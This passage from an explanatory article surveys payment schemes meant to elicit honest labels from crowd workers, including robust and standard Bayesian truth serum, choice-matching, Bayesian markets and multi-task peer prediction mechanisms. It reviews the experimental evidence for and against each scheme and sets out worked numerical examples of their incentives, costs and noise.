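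In the comment example, the imaginary answers make "offensive" look too common instead. With ten workers per comment, those who were not offended would earn more by saying they were, but with twenty, honest answers would again earn the most.

Witkowski and Parkes repair this with a scheme called robust BTS, which works for any group of three or more. Workers still give a label and a forecast, but the requester calculates the pay differently:

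1. The requester takes a second worker's forecast and finds the largest amount by which it could move both up and down without leaving the range from 0 to 1.
2. If the first worker's label is "offensive", the requester raises the forecast by that amount. If it is "not offensive", the requester lowers it by that amount.
3. The requester scores the adjusted forecast against a third worker's label, using the quadratic rule.
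4. The first worker's own forecast earns a second quadratic score against the same label.

Suppose the first worker took offence and the second did not. The second worker's forecast is 0.156, so an honest label from the first worker raises it to 0.312 and a lie lowers it to zero. Given both reactions, the chance that the third worker is offended is 0.254, which is much closer to 0.312. If the second worker was offended too, an honest label raises the forecast from 0.264 to 0.529 and a lie again lowers it to zero. The chance that the third worker is offended is then 0.293, which is slightly closer to 0.529 than to zero, so the honest label still earns more on average. Payments are never negative, but the scheme works only for questions with two answers and still needs a common prior.

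In choice-matching, a later method that Prelec developed with three colleagues, workers answer the question and also make a second choice that the requester can reward directly, such as a forecast. Part of each worker's pay depends on their own forecast, and the rest on the forecasts of other workers who gave the same answer. This replaces the comparison between actual and forecast shares.

An offended worker who says "offensive" shares the results of people who forecast 26.4%, which is also this worker's own best forecast, while one who lies shares the results of people who forecast 15.6%. With the quadratic rule, the lie lowers the shared part of the pay by an average of 0.108², or about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second choice doesn't have to be a forecast. Someone who rates a product could instead pick another product to receive, and would sometimes get the pick of a person who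 gave the same rating. An unhappy customer who gives five stars then risks receiving something that a happy customer would like. The method relies on people who share an opinion also making similar choices.

In Baillon's Bayesian markets, proposed in 2017, workers who answer "yes" may buy an asset that pays out according to the share of "yes" answers, and workers who answer "no" may sell it. If the asset pays 1 cent for every percentage point of "offensive" labels, it is worth 26.4 cents to an offended worker and 15.6 cents to an unoffended one. At a price of 20 cents, the offended worker wants to buy and the unoffended worker wants to sell. Each can make the trade they want only by answering honestly. The bets on other people's answers in the previous section are a simpler version, in which the requester announces the price beforehand.

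### Experiments in which the truth was partly known

Most experiments with BTS pay a bonus to the people with the highest total scores. The proof does not fully cover this case, because someone who wants to finish in the top third may prefer a risky answer to one with a higher average score. Participants rarely know they have that choice, since researchers usually tell them that honesty will raise their score without explaining how.

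Weaver and Prelec tested for false answers by showing people lists of names and terms, from film titles to scientific words, and asking which ones they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of these was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 people worked through 72 items. The BTS groups learned that an MIT professor had invented a way to score honesty and that the top third would receive $25 each. In the other groups, a random third received $25. Half the participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, 117 students received either BTS payments item by item or a flat 25 cents, and claiming to recognise an item paid 25 cents.

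| Share of items people claimed to recognise | No BTS | No BTS, paid per claim | BTS | BTS, paid per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| First experiment, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Second experiment, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

BTS removed nearly all of the exaggeration that the extra payments had caused. It also reduced false claims among people who had no financial reason to exaggerate, probably because they took more care. In the first experiment, the BTS groups spent almost a minute longer on the questions than the other groups. Some false claims remained because they were sincere mistakes. More than half of the BTS group in the second experiment claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because they were thinking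 of "interjection".

These results could come from the payments or merely from the announcement that an algorithm rewards honesty. The second experiment offers some evidence that the payments mattered. After each item, participants in the BTS groups saw what each answer had earned. Among those who also received 25 cents per claim, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the survey, apparently because people learned that exaggerating lost them money.

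A third experiment tested this more directly. Weaver and Prelec told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, without mentioning honesty. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items overall, but their false claims also declined as they went on. In the last quarter of the survey they made fewer than either the flat-pay group or the BTS group from the second experiment, though only the difference from the flat-pay group was statistically significant. The sample is small, but this is the best evidence that people respond to the BTS payments themselves. The payments were fixed amounts taken from the second experiment, so participants were learning from a stable pattern that would not be there at the start of a new set of questions.

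The first experiment also shows that BTS can reward lying. In the group that earned 10 cents per claim and knew nothing of BTS, people exaggerated more than the group had predicted. When Weaver and Prelec calculated BTS scores for this group afterwards, they found that people would have scored +0.23 for claiming to know an invented item and +0.08 for denying it. If enough people lie and the others don't expect it, the lie becomes surprisingly common and earns the reward.

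In a fourth experiment, with 70 people, BTS did better than a signed oath to tell the truth. Everyone earned 15 cents per item they said they recognised. Those who signed the oath claimed to know 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under BTS. The experiment had no control group, so it doesn't show whether the oath had any effect.

The fifth experiment tested a preference, asking participants to vote on whether to donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American agency that funds arts projects. The majority's choice applied to everyone. Support was 44% when the vote was real and 76% when it was hypothetical, because nobody had to pay in the hypothetical vote. Adding BTS to the hypothetical vote brought support down to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with BTS beforehand.

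The payments can't easily explain this drop, because votes in favour scored +0.35 and votes against scored −0.10. Votes in favour scored higher because they were more common than forecast. Participants didn't see these scores before they voted. They had read that honesty would pay, and this seems to have been enough to make them answer more as they would in a real vote. Weaver and Prelec cite an earlier study by Barrage and Lee in which BTS reduced this kind of exaggeration but didn't eliminate it.

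### Coins, dice and confessions

Much larger experiments followed on Mechanical Turk. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 workers to flip a coin five times and paid them 1 cent for every head they reported. They also told about half of the workers to expect a 50-cent bonus if an honesty score put them in the top third. Tails made up 43% of the reported flips without BTS and 47% with it, so BTS closed more than half of the gap to the 50% expected from honest reports.

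In a second experiment, 3,007 workers rolled a die five times and reported the results, earning 1 cent per point. Reports were closer to an even spread under BTS, although people still claimed too many high numbers. One BTS group could see the current score of each answer before choosing, while another had only read that an algorithm would score them. The two groups' reports of individual rolls did not differ significantly.

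Coins and dice are a strange test of BTS, because its main assumption is that a worker's own answer is evidence about other people's answers. An offended worker has some reason to think that others are offended too, but someone whose coin lands on tails learns nothing about other people's coins, since everybody knows that half of all flips are tails. If everyone else were honest, reporting heads and reporting tails would have the same expected information score. The workers who became more honest were therefore probably reacting to the announcement. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also forecast more heads, which they take as support for the main assumption, but it may only mean that liars expect others to lie.

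In the third experiment, workers chose how much they wanted to be paid, from 10 cents to $1, for matching 20 American states with their capitals. BTS changed the amounts they chose, but nobody can say which amounts were honest because there was no known answer to check them against.

The best-known use of BTS is a 2012 survey about misconduct in psychology, by a team that included the method's inventor. The team e-mailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities and received 2,155 responses. Participants reported anonymously whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable practices. They also estimated how many of their colleagues had done so, and how many of those would admit it. For one group, the size of a donation to a charity of their choice depended on their BTS scores, while for the other, the team made a donation regardless of scores.

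| Practice | Admitted without BTS | Admitted with BTS |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected result as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping a study early because the hoped-for result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admissions rose for nine of the ten practices, although only the second and third increases in this table were clearly larger than chance after allowing for the number of comparisons. The relative increase tended to be larger for practices that psychologists found harder to defend. We would expect this if BTS persuaded people to stop hiding things, since they have little reason to hide a practice they consider normal. But the pattern depends a good deal on the few people who admitted falsifying data, and without that item it could be due to chance.

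Crowd workers have also met BTS in labelling work, as one of the fourteen incentive conditions that Shaw and colleagues compared.

### Surveys in which BTS did not help

The case for using BTS in ordinary opinion surveys began to weaken with an attempt to repeat a successful study. Schoenegger (2021), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, gave 402 people seven questions from philosophical studies, on subjects such as torture, free will and moral responsibility. The BTS group, who could win a £1 bonus, answered differently from the control group on four of the seven questions. The differences had no consistent direction, as some answers moved towards the middle of the scale and others towards the ends.

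The statistical test behind this result made it too easy to find differences, because it treated the control group's answers as the exact pattern to expect and ignored chance variation in who was in that group. A test that allowed for chance in both groups found differences on only two questions. The control group also made no forecasts, so forecasting itself could have caused any differences.

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the study in 2022 with 706 people and tried to separate these causes. They registered their plan before collecting any data. Everyone received £1.15 and answered the same seven questions, in one of four groups:

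| Group | People | When they made forecasts | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 178 | After all the questions | None |
| Extra money | 185 | After all the questions | £1 for the top third by "quality" |
| Forecasts only | 173 | With each question | None |
| BTS | 170 | With each question | £1 for the top third by honesty score |

This time the BTS group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-pay group's on any of the seven questions. On one question, about modesty, the *p*-value was 0.007006, just above the threshold of 0.007. The study was large enough to detect what is usually called a small effect, but could have missed a smaller one. Schoenegger and Verheyen conclude that the earlier finding failed to replicate, but leave open whether BTS might work on other questions.

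Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, chose questions that people might prefer not to answer honestly. They asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". Each answer scored from 1 to 5 points, for a total between 10 and 50. Neville and Williams expected BTS to raise the totals by encouraging people to admit to unpopular views.

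All participants earned £1 for a two-part survey, in which they made forecasts alongside their answers. The researchers also promised participants in two of the groups a 50p bonus for each part in which their honesty score was in the top half. One of these groups received the first bonus before starting the second part, to show that the researchers kept their promises.

| Group | Average total |
|---|---|
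| Flat pay | 25.0 |
| BTS, bonuses paid at the end | 23.1 |
| BTS, first bonus paid halfway | 22.9 |

The BTS groups agreed less with the statements, contrary to the prediction. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.36) and very unlikely to be due to chance. Paying the first bonus early made no difference. Neville and Williams also compared the statements individually and found clear differences on four of the ten. BTS participants gave more acceptable answers on three of these, including one about doctors spending too much time on sick older people, and less acceptable answers on the fourth, which was about discrimination against men.

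### Why the results might differ

Schoenegger observed in the 2021 study that any effect in such experiments comes from the instructions, because participants never learn how the score works. This applies to most of the evidence, both favourable and unfavourable. A psychologist who reads that dishonesty will shrink a donation to charity is responding to a claim about BTS, and would respond the same way if the claim were false. Participants could see how particular answers scored only in some of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, and in one group in each of the dice and pricing experiments by Frank and colleagues. Neville and Williams paid their early bonus for a whole set of answers, so it could build trust in the researchers but couldn't teach anyone which answers paid.

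An announcement that an algorithm can detect dishonesty may also make people feel watched. They might then report fewer heads for fear of looking like liars, and agree with fewer prejudiced statements for fear of looking prejudiced. This could explain both the success with coins and the failure with prejudice. Neville and Williams suggest that participants may have tried to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This explanation fits the psychologists less well, since they admitted to more misconduct under BTS, although their survey was anonymous and lying would have cost a charity money.

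In several of the successful experiments, people also had an obvious reason to give false answers. Claims to recognise invented items rose sharply when each claim earned money, which left a large error for BTS to correct. A person on flat pay who answers a question about free will gains nothing by misstating their view, so there may have been little dishonesty for BTS to remove. People on flat pay can still be careless, but carelessness doesn't necessarily bias answers in a particular direction.

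The size of the bonus may matter too. In the first recognition experiment, a one-in-three chance of $25 was worth $8.33, while a participant could gain only about $4 by claiming to know everything. The bonuses were worth an average of 33p per person in Schoenegger and Verheyen's study and 50p in Neville and Williams's. Field, a reviewer of Neville and Williams's plan, warned that the payments might be too small, in a review published by Espinosa and Chambers (2024) in *Do interim payments promote honesty in self-report?* But the coin-flippers became more honest for a bonus worth about 17 cents on average. They had little to gain by lying, since reporting five heads earned only 2.5 cents more on average than reporting honestly.

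There is only weak evidence that forecasting changes people's answers by making them think about other points of view. In Schoenegger and Verheyen's study, people who only made forecasts differed from the flat-pay group on one question out of seven, and even this difference disappeared under the test that allows for chance in both groups. Forecasting can't explain the result of Neville and Williams, or the extra admissions by psychologists, because the control groups in both studies made forecasts too.

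Alternatively, BTS may have made people more honest in Neville and Williams's study, and the researchers may have misread the result. They assumed that honest people would agree more with undesirable statements, but some of the statements may not have embarrassed anyone. Most participants were under 45, and they may have seen nothing shameful in the view that younger people are more productive at work. They could have found it easy to agree with that view and disagreed only after thinking it over.

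Careless clicking could also have raised the flat-pay group's total. A person who clicks at random averages 30 on the ten statements. If attentive people average 23, a group in which 29% click at random would average 25, which is what the flat-pay group scored. A BTS group in which everyone paid attention would then score lower and be more honest. But this mixture should also have made the flat-pay group's totals more spread out, and they were slightly less spread out than those of the BTS groups. The BTS groups also did not consistently take longer over the survey, so greater care probably explains at most part of the gap.

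More admissions are better evidence of honesty for scientific fraud than for a label such as "offensive", because few people would confess to falsifying data if they hadn't done it. With "offensive" labels, some workers may hide that they are offended to fit in with the majority, and others may claim to be offended because it seems the decent thing to say. If BTS raised or lowered the share of "offensive" labels, the change alone would not show which group had become more honest.

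## Payments that compare workers across many tasks

The original peer prediction method requires the requester to already know how opinions are distributed, and the Bayesian truth serum requires workers to make forecasts. A requester with hundreds of similar comments to label needs neither, because they can compare different workers' labels on different comments to estimate how often two workers agree by chance.

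In the example of mild and harsh comments, two honest workers agree about the same comment with probability 0.7425. Across two different comments, their labels match with probability

0.175² + 0.825² = 0.711.

The difference of 0.031 exists only because both workers read the same text. Two workers who always click "not offensive" match every time in both comparisons, so their difference is zero. Multi-task mechanisms are payment schemes that use several items in this way to separate real agreement from chance.

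### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed the first of these payments, for questions with two answers. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Each worker labels several comments, without knowing which colleague will serve as the comparison.
2. For a comment that both have labelled, the worker gains 1 point if the two labels match.
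3. The requester then takes the worker's label on a second comment and the colleague's label on a third. If these match, the worker loses 1 point.
4. The requester repeats this for each comment and multiplies the total by a fixed sum of money, the stake.

The requester can also average the penalty over many other comments instead of using one pair. The average score is the same either way:

| What the worker does | What the colleagues do | Average score per comment |
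|---|---|---|
| Labels honestly | Label honestly | 0.031 |
| Always clicks "not offensive" | Label honestly | 0 |
| Clicks at random | Label honestly | 0 |
| Reverses every label | Label honestly | −0.031 |
| Always clicks "not offensive" | Always click "not offensive" | 0 |
| Reverses every label | Reverse every label | 0.031 |

Offended workers gained by lying under plain agreement pay, but here they lose points by lying. A worker earns a point for matching a colleague's label on the same comment and loses a point for matching a colleague's label on a different comment. If an offended worker reports "not offensive", the label matches with probability 0.736 on the same comment and 0.825 on a different one, so the worker loses 0.089 points on average. For an honest "offensive" label, the probabilities are 0.264 and 0.175, so the worker gains 0.089 points on average. An unoffended worker gains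 an average of 0.019 points by reporting honestly and loses 0.019 by lying.

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each item has a true answer, that careful workers find it at least half the time, and that careless ones do no better than chance. They prove that careful, honest work is then an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if workers differ in ability and treat some items differently from others. Shnayder and colleagues later gave a shorter proof that doesn't need a true answer. It requires only that when one worker finds an item offensive, another is more likely to find it offensive too, so it suits subjective labels.

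If all workers reverse every label, they earn the same as if they had all been honest, because reversed labels match just as often. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that this matters in practice, because workers would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it.

A more practical problem is that the reward shrinks when one label is rare. If a share *s* of comments is harsh, and harsh and mild comments offend shares *a* and *b* of workers, an honest worker's average score is

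2 × *s*(1 − *s*) × (*a* − *b*)².

This formula gives the 0.031 above when half the comments are harsh, and 0.006 when only 5% are. For the photographs, half of which show a tree that workers spot 90% of the time, it gives 0.32, so the same stake provides about ten times as much incentive as it does when half the comments are harsh. Dasgupta and Ghosh's printed formula for their own model lacks the leading 2, but this does not affect their proof.

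### More than two labels

Simple matching can go wrong when workers choose from several labels and some of the labels overlap. Suppose workers can call a comment "fine", "rude" or "hateful". The table shows how often pairs of honest workers give each combination of labels, with the frequency expected by chance in brackets. Overall, 60% of labels are "fine", 22% "rude" and 18% "hateful".

| First worker | Second worker: "fine" | Second worker: "rude" | Second worker: "hateful" |
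|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine" | 50% (36%) | 7% (13.2%) | 3% (10.8%) |
| "Rude" | 7% (13.2%) | 8% (4.8%) | 7% (4.0%) |
| "Hateful" | 3% (10.8%) | 7% (4.0%) | 8% (3.2%) |

If the requester pays workers for matching labels and subtracts the matches expected by chance, honest workers average 0.219 points per comment. If all workers instead answer "hateful" whenever they find a comment rude or hateful, they average 0.28. The requester then pays more for labels that no longer distinguish rude comments from hateful ones.

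Shnayder and colleagues prove that simple matching is safe only when each label makes every other label less likely. This condition is plausible when workers say whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but not when they give marks on a scale, because an essay that one person marks 2 out of 5 is more likely than most to get a 3 from someone else. They tested the condition on 325,523 marks that students on a large online course platform had given each other's work, on 104 questions from 17 courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of those with more.

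Their remedy, correlated agreement, also rewards certain pairs of different labels. For each pair of labels *i* and *j*, the requester needs to know whether

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(one worker says *i* and the other says *j*) − P(*i*) × P(*j*)

is positive. If it is, the pair counts as a match. The requester then proceeds as before, adding a point for a match on the shared item and subtracting one for a match across different items.

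Honest workers earn the sum of all the positive values of Δ. Any other way of reporting leaves out some positive values or includes some negative ones, so it can't earn more. A worker who ignores the item averages zero, because the values in each row and column of the table sum to zero.

In the three-label example, "rude" with "hateful" now counts as a match. Honest workers and workers who merge the two labels both average 0.28 points, so merging no longer pays more. A worker who finds a comment rude earns the same for "rude" as for "hateful", so a requester who cares about the difference has to rely on the worker's goodwill. Shnayder and colleagues estimate that about half of the 104 course questions had overlapping marks of this kind. They also prove that no payment of the same type can do better if it uses only the signs of Δ, and that in some cases even knowing all the probabilities would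 not help.

A requester who doesn't know the signs can learn them from the labels. To stop workers from influencing their own scoring rule, the requester splits the items into two halves and scores each half using the signs learned from the other. The guarantee is then only approximate, and the number of items required grows with the cube of the number of possible labels. Going from two possible labels to five requires about 16 times as many items, and halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

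### Paying for shared information

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, describes a more general approach that Kong had developed with Schoenebeck. The requester pays each worker according to the mutual information between their labels and a colleague's, which is a measure of how much one set of labels reveals about the other. The best-known version, due to Claude Shannon, is

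sum over all pairs of labels of P(*i*, *j*) × ln[P(*i*, *j*) ÷ (P(*i*) × P(*j*))].

This comes to 0.0054 for honest workers in the two-label comment example and zero for anyone who ignores the comments. It is useful because workers cannot increase it by altering their own labels without seeing the colleague's. Merging labels, adding random errors or not reading the comments can only remove information from them. Several measures have this property, including the average payment under correlated agreement.

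But the requester has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of labels. Because of the logarithm, no fixed number of items gives an estimate that is right on average, so the guarantee is exact only with infinitely many items. Kong solves this by using the determinant of the table of joint probabilities as the measure, since it requires only multiplication and addition. With two labels, the payment works as follows.

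1. The requester takes the comments that two workers have both labelled and splits them into two groups, each with at least two comments.
2. In each group, the requester counts how many comments both called offensive, how many neither did, how many only the first did and how many only the second did.
3. The determinant for each group is (both × neither) − (only the first × only the second).
4. The payment is the first group's determinant times the second group's.

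Suppose that in the first 50 comments the counts are 3, 36, 6 and 5, so the determinant is 3 × 36 − 6 × 5 = 78. In the second 50 they are 2, 35, 7 and 6, so the determinant is 28. The payment is 78 × 28 = 2,184 points, which the requester then converts into money. If the first worker always clicks "not offensive", the counts for "both" and "only the first" are zero in each group, so the payment is zero. If two workers have opposite tastes, both determinants tend to be negative, but their product is still positive, so neither worker has a reason to imitate the other.

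With *C* possible labels, the method needs only 2*C* items, and the requester doesn't need to know how opinions are distributed. Honesty is each worker's best choice whatever rule the others follow. The method also discourages workers from merging labels, because if a worker reports "rude" and "hateful" as a single label, the table has a determinant of zero.

The proof covers workers who already have an opinion. As Kong notes, no such payment can make effort worthwhile for a worker whose colleagues make no effort. The proof also assumes that each worker follows the same rule for every item, which correlated agreement does not require. A worker who reads a random half of the comments and clicks "not offensive" on the rest still meets this assumption. Doing so halves each determinant, so the worker earns a quarter of the pay for half the effort.

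### The peer truth serum

Instead of subtracting chance agreement, the requester can pay more for a match on a rarer label. If the worker's label *x* makes up a share *R*(*x*) of the labels, the peer truth serum pays

1 ÷ *R*(*x*) if a colleague gave the same label to the same item, and nothing otherwise.

*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) tested an early version in which the requester fixes each label's share beforehand. Workers can then collect the largest reward by all giving the rarest label. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) removes this opportunity by calculating the shares from the whole batch of labels. If everyone says "offensive", that label's share is 100% and a match pays only 1.

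In the comment example, workers can expect the following if their colleagues are honest:

| The worker's own reaction | Honest label | False label |
|---|---|---|
| Offended | 0.264 ÷ 0.175 = 1.51 | 0.736 ÷ 0.825 = 0.89 |
| Not offended | 0.844 ÷ 0.825 = 1.02 | 0.156 ÷ 0.175 = 0.89 |

On average, a worker who clicks without reading earns exactly 1, whichever labels they choose, and honest workers earn 1.108. With two labels, the excess of 0.108 equals Cohen's kappa, so the payment rewards agreement beyond chance.

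If reading takes 1 cent's worth of effort, the requester needs a stake of about 9.2 cents per point. A match on "offensive" then pays 52.8 cents and a match on "not offensive" pays 11.2 cents. These are the same amounts as in the earlier matching scheme based on the work of Jurca and Faltings, but the requester no longer has to know the percentages in advance. Workers who all click "offensive" now earn 9.2 cents each, compared with 52.8 cents under the earlier scheme and an average of 10.2 cents for honest workers.

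Workers don't need to hold the same beliefs or know each label's share. But each worker must believe that their own opinion raises the chance of a colleague giving the same label by a larger factor than it raises the chance of any other label. Radanovic and colleagues call this the self-predicting condition. It allows some overlap between labels. For example, a reading of 26 degrees from one sensor also makes readings of 25 and 27 from another sensor more likely, but usually by a smaller factor than a reading of 26.

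The condition narrowly fails in the three-label example. A worker who finds a comment rude expects a colleague to say "rude" with probability 0.364, which is 1.65 times that label's overall share. The same worker expects a colleague to say "hateful" with probability 0.318, which is 1.77 times its share, so reporting "hateful" pays better.

The batch also has to be large enough. If the shares come from only two items, the payment is equivalent to Dasgupta and Ghosh's and has the same trouble with overlapping labels. Suppose the rarest label has a share of 5%. With 10 items, honesty is guaranteed to pay most only if a worker's opinion raises any other label's chances by at most 19% of the proportional increase for the worker's own label. With 100 items, the limit is 96%.

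*Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2016) proposes a similar payment that works in the three-label example. The requester uses pairs of other workers to find the share *f*(*x*) of items on which both say *x*, and pays 1 ÷ √*f*(*x*) for a match on *x*. "Rude" and "hateful" each have a share of 8%, so a match on either pays 3.54. The worker who finds a comment rude is more likely to match on "rude", so saying it earns more on average (1.29 against 1.13).

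Kamble and colleagues prove that this always works with enough items, provided all workers respond to each kind of item with the same probabilities. They offer a separate version for workers with differing standards, but it is limited to two labels. They also show that honesty pays more than choosing labels at random, but only conjecture that it pays at least as much as any other rule all workers might follow.

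### How strong the guarantees are

Besides making honesty an equilibrium, these payments can offer three stronger guarantees:

- **Informed truthfulness:** no joint plan pays more than honesty by everyone, and any plan in which someone ignores the items pays less.
- **Strong truthfulness:** every joint plan pays less than honesty by everyone, unless all workers swap the labels around in the same way, for example by reversing them.
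- **Dominant truthfulness:** honesty pays a worker best whatever the others do. It pays strictly more than anything except swapping labels if at least one colleague whose opinions are informative about the worker's own is honest.

Kong points out that a payment scheme can have dominant truthfulness, where honesty is each worker's best choice, but lack informed truthfulness, because some joint plan would still pay all the workers more. The determinant payment provides both guarantees.

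| Payment | What it needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Matches minus chance matches | Labels that make every other label less likely | Strong truthfulness |
| Correlated agreement | Knowledge of which labels go together | Informed truthfulness, and sometimes strong |
| Correlated agreement with learned signs | Many items | Approximate informed truthfulness |
| Mutual information | Infinitely many items | Dominant truthfulness |
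| Determinant | Twice as many items as labels, and workers who treat all items alike | Dominant and informed truthfulness |
| Peer truth serum | Many items and the self-predicting condition | Honesty is an equilibrium and pays more than other common rules, except swapped labels |
| Square-root version | Many items and workers who respond alike | Honesty is an equilibrium and pays more than random choice |

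All of these guarantees assume that the items look alike until someone judges them, so workers cannot coordinate on a surface feature such as a comment's length. Every payment in the table still has uninformative equilibria, but workers no longer earn more in them than by reporting honestly.

The Halloween experiment by Gao and colleagues showed that workers may not notice this. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations, by some of the same researchers, in which participants gradually shift towards whatever has paid best. In these simulations, honesty was considerably more stable under payments that reward it most. Simulated participants respond to small differences in pay more reliably than people do, so the simulations are modest support.

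### Experiments with workers and students

Faltings and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The right answer was 34. They told some workers that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average, to tempt them into a lazy guess, and told others that the average was 34.

Workers on flat pay received 5 cents. The rest received 1 cent plus a possible bonus. Agreement pay gave a bonus of 4 cents for a count within one of another worker's. A simplified peer truth serum paid a bonus of 6 cents for most matches but only 1 cent for a match close to the average the workers had been told. The last group was paid under a simplified Bayesian truth serum. The table shows how far each group's average count was from 34.

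| Payment | Told the average was 60 | Told the average was 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Agreement pay | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 11.74 | 8.16 |

For workers who had heard the misleading figure, the peer truth serum did clearly better than flat pay (*p* = 0.009), but its advantage over agreement pay could be chance (*p* = 0.06). When the figure was right, the serum made no clear difference. The Bayesian truth serum did badly, apparently because it confused people; the share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%.

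Some of the gap between the serum and flat pay may have arisen because different advertised wages attracted different kinds of workers. When Faltings and colleagues repeated the flat-pay version at 1 cent instead of 5, the error among workers told "60" was 2.84, smaller than under agreement pay. Workers could also infer from the serum's payments that 60 was a poor guess. And the requester had to know which wrong answer workers were drawn to, a requirement that the later version of the serum avoids by using the batch of labels.

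Radanovic and colleagues tested that later version on students at EPFL, a Swiss university, who graded one another's quizzes in an artificial intelligence course. Three groups took turns with three kinds of reward, all given as bonus course points: a fixed number of points, points for agreement, and points set by the peer truth serum. A short tutorial explained each reward with an example. The students had the correct solutions in front of them, and the researchers treated the teaching assistants' grades as the truth.

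On the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions and the rewards made no significant difference. The researchers then raised the number to ten for the third quiz:

| Reward | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 14 | 11.98% |
| Agreement | 16 | 10.48% |
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.88% |

The serum's advantage was statistically significant over both the fixed reward (*p* = 0.0497) and agreement pay (*p* = 0.026). This evidence is thin because it comes from 46 students and only one of three quizzes. The effect may have appeared in the third quiz because it involved more grading, but the result could also be due to chance.

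Kamble and colleagues tested on Mechanical Turk whether workers could understand payments that depend on how popular a label is. Their payment led to more truthful behaviour than an earlier multi-task payment by Radanovic and Faltings (*p* = 0.02). A simpler rule may have helped. The test compared two payments of the same family, so it doesn't show that either would lead to more truthful behaviour than a flat fee.

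The counting and grading experiments had right answers, so the researchers could measure errors. A payment that improves counting or grading probably does so by making people look more carefully. It could also make workers look more carefully when they label offensive comments, but these results cannot show whether they would then report an unpopular opinion.

### What it costs to make workers look

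The multi-task payments give workers a reason to read only if the stake is large enough. Take the 1 cent's worth of effort again, and suppose the requester adds a constant so that no single payment is negative. The average cost of an honest label in the comment example would be:

| Payment | Half of comments harsh | 5% of comments harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Matches minus chance matches | 33 cents | $1.69 |
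| Peer truth serum | 10.2 cents | 20.7 cents |

In every case, a worker who never reads would also get all but 1 cent of this. The peer truth serum works better with rare labels because it pays more for matching on them. Labels on which workers agree more would need a smaller stake. With two labels and a kappa of 0.46, the figure given earlier for a set of hate speech labels, about 2.2 cents would be enough, compared with 9.2 cents for the comments.

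These figures hold only if the colleagues read too. If only one colleague in ten reads and the others click at random in the usual proportions, reading earns a tenth of the normal gain, so the requester needs ten times the stake. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any nonzero chance that a reliable and honest person labels each item. But if that chance is small and nobody else reads, the stake has to be very large to make reading worthwhile for the first worker.

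The requester also has to find out how much reward workers need to make an effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest gradually raising rewards and watching how accuracy changes. Radanovic and colleagues propose an auction in which workers name the lowest stake at which they would do the job. The requester turns away a fixed share of them, starting with those who named the highest stakes, and everyone who remains works for the same cut-off stake. If half are turned away, each item needs at least four workers at the start so that two are left to compare. Workers who share their earnings could still agree to name high stakes, but turning away a larger share means more of them would have to join in.

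### How noisy the payments are

A worker's actual payment can differ a good deal from the average. Suppose an honest worker and one who always clicks "not offensive" each label 100 comments, and every label is scored against a different honest colleague. With the stakes above, the honest worker earns $1 more on average, just enough to cover the effort of reading. Under the peer truth serum, the worker who didn't read would still earn more than the honest one in about one case in five. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the worker who didn't read would earn more in over a quarter of cases, even with the penalty averaged over many comments. After 1,000 comments, these figures would fall to well under 1% and about 3%, respectively.

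The determinant payment is even noisier. If the requester compares an honest worker with a single colleague on 100 comments, the payment is negative more than a third of the time, while someone who always gives the same answer gets exactly zero. Kong's scheme reduces the noise by adding up the results of comparing a worker with every colleague. But a strong guarantee about average pay may mean little to workers who can't see from their own earnings that honesty pays more.

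Scoring each label against several colleagues helps with the other payments too, but it cannot remove the luck of which items a worker gets. Radanovic and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which sensors play the role of workers, based on four weeks of nitrogen dioxide levels at 116 places in Strasbourg. All the sensors reported honestly, yet those that stayed in one place averaged anywhere from about 0 to 60 points per reading. The highest-scoring sensors were probably in places with pollution levels that were rare elsewhere. When the simulation moved the sensors at random every hour, the averages ranged only from 4 to 13. A requester who gives one worker all the comments from the same forum could create similar inequalities.

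Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several payment schemes on three million assessments by students on the online course platform edX. Correlated agreement produced the least variation in rewards. But under every scheme, students would have gained relatively little from making an effort, because they often disagreed with one another. Disagreement also keeps the reward for effort small in the comment example, and this problem is likely to be more common with subjective labels than with factual ones.

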